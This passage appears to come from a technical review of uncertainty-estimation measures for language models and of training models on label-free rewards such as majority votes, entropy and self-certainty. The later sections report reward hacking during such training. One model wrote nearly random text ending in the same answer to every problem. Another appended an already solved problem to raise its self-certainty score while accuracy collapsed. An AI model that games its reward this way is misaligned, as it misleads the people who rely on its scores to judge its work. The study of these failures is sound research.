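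| Output | With token probabilities | With text only | Support for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Entropy or top-label probability | Share of repeated answers | Direct comparisons |
| One short answer | Hybrid of probability and agreement | Agreement in meaning among samples | Direct comparisons |
| Short answer, many valid options | Token entropy, or agreement on a complete list | Agreement on a complete list | A few question sets |
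| Long factual text | Support for each claim from other samples | The same | Direct comparisons |
| Open-ended text | LLM judge with a rubric | The same | Partly inferred |

For a single short answer, a system can use CoCoA, a hybrid measure that multiplies the uncertainty of the model's answer by how much other samples differ from it in meaning. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared CoCoA on four question-answering tasks with stated confidence, sequence probability and agreement between samples. CoCoA was the most reliable overall.

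If token probabilities are available, a system can assess long texts with claim-conditioned probability, which needs no extra samples. This measure checks whether the other likely words at each position would change the meaning of a claim. In the LM-Polygraph tests on English biographies by Mistral 7B, it had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the plain probability of the claim's words. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) reports that measures designed for short answers also work on claims with some adaptation, but less well than on trivia questions.

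The last row has the weakest support. Studies have compared judges with human ratings of chat answers and translations, but confirming the choice would require comparing judges with uncertainty scores on poems or speeches.

### Four tasks

Classifying a product review is the simplest case. The model outputs one of three words, and the target is the label a careful person would choose. The request is clear even when a review is hard to classify, such as one that praises a product's price and criticises its quality, so the system doesn't need to ask the user for clarification. If the model returns token probabilities, the system can calculate the entropy over the three labels and use labelled reviews to measure how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

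One exception is a model that reasons before answering, because its token probabilities are a poor guide to its mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using a model trained on the labelling task instead. If none is available, repeating the whole run several times may work instead.

When a user asks for the capital of France, the target is correctness and there is one short right answer, so the system samples several answers and combines their agreement with the probability of the answer it will give. The same question about South Africa belongs in another row of the table because the country has three capitals. If ten samples gave Pretoria five times, Cape Town three times and Bloemfontein twice, the semantic entropy would be 1.03 nats, and a selector designed for questions with one right answer would flag all ten correct replies as doubtful. If the user asks for all the capitals instead,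 the question has a single right answer again.

For a biography, the system first checks whether the name is ambiguous, since two well-known people may share it. Once the user has settled which person is meant, the system splits the text into claims and scores each one by how well other samples support it. It then marks the doubtful claims for the reader. To measure completeness too, the system needs outside documents.

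For a poem about the sea, the first step, defining "good", takes the most work. "Good" might mean that the poem has fourteen lines, avoids clichés or pleases a particular reader. A program can count the lines, and a judge with a rubric can rate the other qualities. The system shouldn't treat disagreement among sampled poems as a sign of poor quality. Calibrating the judge requires ratings from the intended readers.

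The studies above support choosing a measure by task, as well as several of the individual choices. None of them tested the whole procedure, in which an error in one step can cause errors in the next.

### How well ambiguity detection works

The usual way to detect an ambiguous question is to have a model write several clarified versions of it, answer each one and measure how much the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answers are unnecessary and can mislead. A model that knows little about the subject may give the same guess for every version, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two versions that mean the same thing, which makes the question look ambiguous.

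Their method uses only the clarified versions, grouping those with the same meaning, estimating how likely each interpretation is and calculating the entropy. Suppose a question about the face on the ten-dollar bill could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money. If the three interpretations have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39 nats. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 1.10 nats, and asking for clarification is more worthwhile.

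Across three benchmarks, which included questions about images and requests for database queries, the method had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers. The difference in output tokens was larger, with the method using 4 to 26 times fewer. On ordinary questions, both approaches had their best results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about 0.72.

Even an AUROC of 0.72 is low for a step that controls what the system does next. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are ambiguous, and a detector flags 60% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones, which are typical rates at roughly this AUROC. It flags 12 ambiguous questions and 24 clear ones, so two of every three requests for clarification are unnecessary, and it still misses 8 ambiguous questions. Where interruptions are disruptive, the system could instead answer under a stated assumption, such as "for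 the US bill".

Some correctly detected ambiguities also make no difference to the answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to the highest occupied floor or to the tip, but Nahum and colleagues point out that both readings may lead to the same building. Their method doesn't cover clear questions with several valid answers, such as a request to name a desert animal, so a selector needs a separate check for these.

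### Mixed requests and wrong guesses

A single request can call for several kinds of output. "Classify this complaint and draft a reply" produces a label and a text. The system can split the response and score the label by its entropy, the factual statements by their support and the tone with a judge. Averaging these scores would hide problems. For example, a confidence of 0.95 for the label and 0.35 for an important statement about refunds would average to 0.65. It makes more sense to keep the scores separate and hold back the reply if the statement fails. This design is inferred from how the measures work and has not been tested.

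A selector will sometimes misjudge the kind of output, and some mistakes do more harm than others. In the LM-Polygraph table, using agreement among samples instead of sequence probability on the shortest outputs lowers the prediction-rejection ratio by 0.07, while using sequence probability instead of agreement on the longest outputs lowers it by 0.37. Agreement is therefore the safer default for factual outputs when the kind of output is unclear, provided there is enough compute to generate the samples. *Why Don't You Know?* also supports this default, with strong results for agreement on mixed questions.

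### Different scales and thresholds that don't transfer

A selector that uses several measures produces scores that can't be compared directly. An entropy of 0.8 means substantial doubt about a review's label, while a support of 0.8 means that most samples support a claim. To make scores comparable, Vashurin and colleagues use labelled outputs to fit a curve that predicts quality from each raw score. The curve never rises as uncertainty increases, so it keeps the order of the outputs. Suppose the model's labels are right 70% of the time for reviews with an entropy near 0.8, and claims with a support of 0.8 are right 85% of the time. Those percentages become the new scores, and a threshold then has the same meaning for both.

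The fitted curve may be wrong for new data. Bakman and colleagues tested 19 estimators for a related problem. They chose thresholds on 500 labelled answers to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share caught on 1,000 trivia questions. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual shares for Llama 3 8B, in percentage points. The column headings show where the 500 answers came from.

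| Estimator | Same trivia set | Other factual questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

With a gap of 17 points, a system meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 63%, or catch 97% but reject many more right answers than planned. The size of the gap depends on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap for average log-probability was no larger with mathematics (4.9 points) than with the same trivia set (5.5 points).

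The system's own instructions can also make the scores less reliable. When the researchers added a prompt telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation, many estimators became worse at detecting errors, though agreement among samples was affected less than the other approaches. Spelling mistakes in the question had little effect.

Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, a study of when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Across 8 small models, 8 estimators and 14 datasets, they found that the distribution of scores depended more on the model and the estimator than on the data. They therefore built a ready-made calibration set that lets a system start on a new task without labels from that task.

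The two findings can both be true. A threshold that selects the least confident 30% of questions depends only on the distribution of scores, so it can work on a new task if the scores are distributed the same way. A threshold meant to catch 80% of errors also depends on how often the model is wrong at each score, which can change even when the distribution of scores does not. It is safer to set this second kind of threshold using labels from the new task.

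### Choosing one measure or averaging several

A system could avoid the choice by calculating many measures and combining them. Bakman and colleagues did this with all 19 estimators. To put the scores on one scale, they subtracted each estimator's mean $\mu_i$ from its score $s_i$ and divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$s_i' = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They also tried fitting each score to correctness with 100 labelled answers and then learning a weight for each. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios.

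| Method | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single estimator | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average on one scale | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Averaging estimators on a common scale needs no correctness labels for the averaging itself. Averaging matched or beat the best single estimator on trivia but did worse than it on mathematics, while learned weights matched or beat it in all four cases. This comparison puts the averages at a disadvantage, because the best single estimator is known only after the test. A selector that picked a merely decent estimator would have done worse than the best one.

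Running 19 estimators on every request takes a lot of computation, and many of them overlap. Agnimo and colleagues found that sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and a version of CoCoA ranked outputs similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.78, so averaging those three would probably add little. They also caution that a low correlation between two estimators doesn't prove that combining them will help.

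Averaging scores doesn't help if they are all the wrong kind of measure. If every score counts variety as uncertainty, a good poem will still score poorly for being unusual. A sensible compromise is to use the task to choose the kind of measure, then average two or three dissimilar estimators of that kind if doing so improves results on labelled examples.

### Rules or a learned selector

Written rules need few labels and are easy to inspect, but they can't adjust to a model whose scores behave unusually. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested a partial alternative that learns how to interpret scores according to ambiguity. One small network predicts errors on clear questions and another on ambiguous ones. A third estimates the probability $\hat{a}$ that the question is ambiguous, and the final error score mixes the two predictions:

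$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat{a}\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

With Qwen3-14B on a set that contains many ambiguous questions, taking ambiguity into account raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. But a network that combined six estimators without using ambiguity scored 0.56, and adding ambiguity raised its score only to 0.57. On trivia, adding ambiguity raised the network's score from 0.79 to 0.80. Most of the benefit could therefore be obtained by combining estimators, without using ambiguity.

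It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising ambiguity. The ambiguity network had an AUROC of only about 0.73 on the first set and 0.62 on trivia, yet its predictions often helped more than the true ambiguity labels. In the most striking case, one weak estimator's ratio on trivia rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with predicted ambiguity but stayed at 0.20 with the true labels. The predictions may have included other clues about whether the answer was right.

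A learned selector can also make results worse when training data is scarce. The researchers had only 234 training examples and 100 test questions for a set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. On this set, a second version of their method, which adjusts the error score by the predicted ambiguity, lowered the ratio of SAR from 0.68 to −0.32, so the system tended to reject the better answers.

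Rules are therefore the more cautious starting point for a new system. The labelled outputs it collects for calibration can later be used to train a selector. A fair test of the selector would use a realistic mixture of outputs, including labels, short answers and long texts, and would count its mistakes in identifying the kind of task. It should also compare the selector with two simpler designs that it has to beat: using agreement among samples for every task, and taking a simple average of a few estimators.

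## Do the measures still work when models are trained to raise them?

Label-free scores can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from a model, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually comes from comparing each answer with a reference answer. Rewarding agreement, low entropy or confidence instead makes it possible to train on unlabelled questions, but training then raises the score whether or not the answers improve.

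### One update with a right majority and one with a wrong majority

In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer in the sample and 0 if it doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If the majority answer has probability $p$, and $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model, the probability that maximises the reward minus the penalty is:

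$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

A real update moves only part of the way towards $p'$, but a full step is easier to follow. The earlier model names Australia's capital as Canberra with a probability of 0.5, Sydney with 0.4 and Melbourne with 0.1. If "Canberra" wins the vote and $\beta = 1$, one full step raises its probability to 0.73 and lowers that of "Sydney" to 0.22. A second full step raises "Canberra" to 0.88.

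Suppose another model starts with the first two probabilities swapped. "Sydney" wins the vote and its probability rises to 0.73 and then 0.88, while the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.40 to 0.22 and then 0.10. Entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.72 and then 0.42 nats in both models, so an entropy-based measure shows the same improvement for both.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote can be wrong. One is an unlucky sample. When the first model answers eight times, "Sydney" outnumbers "Canberra" about 30% of the time. Sampling more answers reduces this risk. But the model's most probable answer may also be wrong, and Wang and colleagues note that this error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

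Wrong votes do less damage than one might expect, because most of the sampled answers can still get the correct reward. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the initial votes were right but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose ten sampled answers are all wrong and only two of them match. The matching pair wins the vote and gets a reward of 1, while the other eight correctly get 0. Training on these rewards still makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer that won the vote.

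### Four kinds of reward

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes EMPO, which trains a model to lower its semantic entropy, the spread of its sampled answers over different meanings. Each answer's reward is the share of samples with the same meaning. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. EMPO skips questions with very high entropy, where the answers are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where more training risks overconfidence.

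Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities $p_t$ are from equal probabilities for all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. For an answer of $n$ tokens, it is:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln\frac{1/V}{p_t(v)}$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51. Computing the score doesn't require comparing answers.

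The table gives some of the main results, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | School mathematics | 67.3 | 79.2 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | Programming | 9.3 | 15.3 |

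TTRL trained on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It didn't help on every test. The same model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics with true labels scored 82.6% on school mathematics, slightly higher than with Intuitor, but only 8.5% on programming.

Some gains come from models learning to produce usable answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B often produced repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on school mathematics. Training with Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%, and it is very unlikely that the whole gain reflects new mathematical ability.

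*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning for translations and summaries. It samples 64 texts, clusters their embeddings and keeps the largest cluster. The text in that cluster with the highest average similarity to the others becomes the preferred example, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on such pairs, making the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one.

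Jiang and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from four languages into English. Semantic voting raised all 24 scores for word overlap with a reference translation. Having the model judge its own texts lowered 15 of the 24, and training for low entropy lowered 9, in one case from 20.2 to 0. But training for low entropy sometimes worked better than semantic voting, and clearly so with Llama 3B on news summaries. Like other agreement scores, semantic voting favours typical texts over original ones.

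### When training collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose as fast as it did with true labels, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because when all the answers to a problem are identical, they all match the majority.

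He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards, and performance rose and then fell with each. Rewarding sequence probability made answers too short, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Performance fell more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The damage can spread to other tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that after a collapse on mathematics, models trained for low entropy or high self-certainty also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models trained on majority votes did not get worse at these tasks, perhaps because they had mainly learned to give a fixed final answer and their reasoning stayed largely intact.

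Collapse depends on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw stable performance with 32 or 128 problems but collapse with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Each problem pushes the model towards that problem's own majority answer, but all the problems also push on shared parameters, such as a general preference for one answer. With $N$ problems, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, so its answer takes longer to settle. The shared push doesn't weaken, and it has more time to take over. In a simplified model, this happens above a critical number of problems:

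$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G(a)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, and $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance between answers. $G(a)$ shrinks as the initial confidence $a$ grows, so the critical number of problems is higher for models that start out more confident. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In experiments with a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

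Whether and when training fails also depends on the starting model. With majority-vote rewards, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, but for a Qwen model already trained to reason, more than 80% of the rewards were accurate throughout. He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit, not an engineering problem. However, their longest runs used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the evidence is stronger for small base models than for large, heavily trained ones.

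### Existing knowledge or existing errors?

Zhang and colleagues believe that EMPO teaches a model to choose good reasoning it had already learned, rather than adding new skills. A paper by He and colleagues describes the same process less favourably, as sharpening whatever the model already prefers. The two descriptions predict the same result when the first vote is right, so only questions on which the first vote is wrong can help decide between them.

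He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, rewarding low entropy. The model's answers stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 of 25 problems, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on one. But training on six other problems, where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong, corrected the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the single-problem training, so the model's most confident answers to them were already usually right.

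Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on wrong votes can still improve a model. Each update combines the adjustments from hundreds of problems, and one problem's adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the errors in the votes push in unrelated directions, they cancel out. The researchers compared the direction of each update with the direction that true labels would give, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Updates from majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested.

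The type of error mattered more than the number. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the score at about 1, but flipping 20% by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones lowered it to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, the update pointed away from the right direction. A misconception that affects many questions could do similar damage.

In a training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's initial majority vote was wrong on 66 of 134 held-out hard problems. After 20 steps, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. This is evidence that training can correct existing errors, not only reinforce them. On a broader set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training with true labels. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among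 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Most of the gain therefore came from the model more often giving answers it could already find by voting.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that models need existing knowledge to improve with self-generated rewards. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science, which their earlier training had covered well, but not on graph puzzles. Llama models did not improve in any of the three areas, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama when they trained it on the test questions. A small Llama model did improve when it was trained on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning.

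### Choosing among correct answers

When all the answers to a question are correct, correctness can't rank them, but other signals might. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) kept questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered correctly in all eight attempts. They ranked each question's eight answers by average token entropy, by the model's own pairwise judgments, or by pairwise judgments from a stronger model, Qwen3-30B. They then trained the smaller model to favour the higher-ranked answers and tested it on other questions, including harder ones.

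The table gives accuracy in percent. The first and last columns show results for a method that learns from the whole ranking, and the middle column shows results for DPO on the best and worst answers.

| Ranking signal | Long sums, whole ranking | School mathematics, DPO | School mathematics, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 10.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Low token entropy | 22.4 | 71.2 | 70.5 |
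| The model's own judgments | 18.8 | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Stronger model's judgments | 19.7 | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| Random order | – | 67.7 | 64.6 |

Token entropy beat the model's own judgments in all three columns and the stronger judge in two. On school mathematics, entropy rankings correlated at 0.56 with the stronger judge's, while the small model's own judgments correlated at −0.2, so it tended to prefer answers that the stronger judge ranked lower. No people rated the answers, so the correlations measure agreement between models, not quality. Low entropy did not help a version of the model already trained to follow instructions. Such training lowers entropy overall, which may make differences in entropy less informative.

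### What the score is worth after training

Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 of those right, but only 4 of the other 20. Unanimity is then a useful sign of correctness. If training makes the model unanimous on all 100 and it gets 78 right, accuracy has risen only from 76% to 78%, and agreement can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

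Wilson and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. Before training, the average share of answers that matched the majority vote was 9 points higher than the model's accuracy. This gap grew to 15 points after 20 steps of majority-vote training, but stayed at 9 to 10 points when the model was trained with true labels. Using agreement to estimate accuracy would therefore have overstated the improvement from majority-vote training.

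Switching to another score from the same model may not solve the problem. He et al. found that majority-vote training lowered entropy faster than training with true labels did, so low entropy after majority-vote training is not independent evidence that the answers are right.

A score can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones after a model is trained to raise it. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers to 500 mathematics problems better after Intuitor training than after training with true labels. They needed the correct answers to find this out, because the score could have risen in the same way even if the separation had disappeared. In another run, they computed the reward with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training began adding an already solved problem to its answers, which raised the score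 while accuracy collapsed.

A score used as a reward therefore needs a check that training doesn't optimise. Shafayat and colleagues recommend holding out a small labelled set and using it to decide when to stop training. For code and formal proofs, tests or a proof checker can provide this check without recorded answers.
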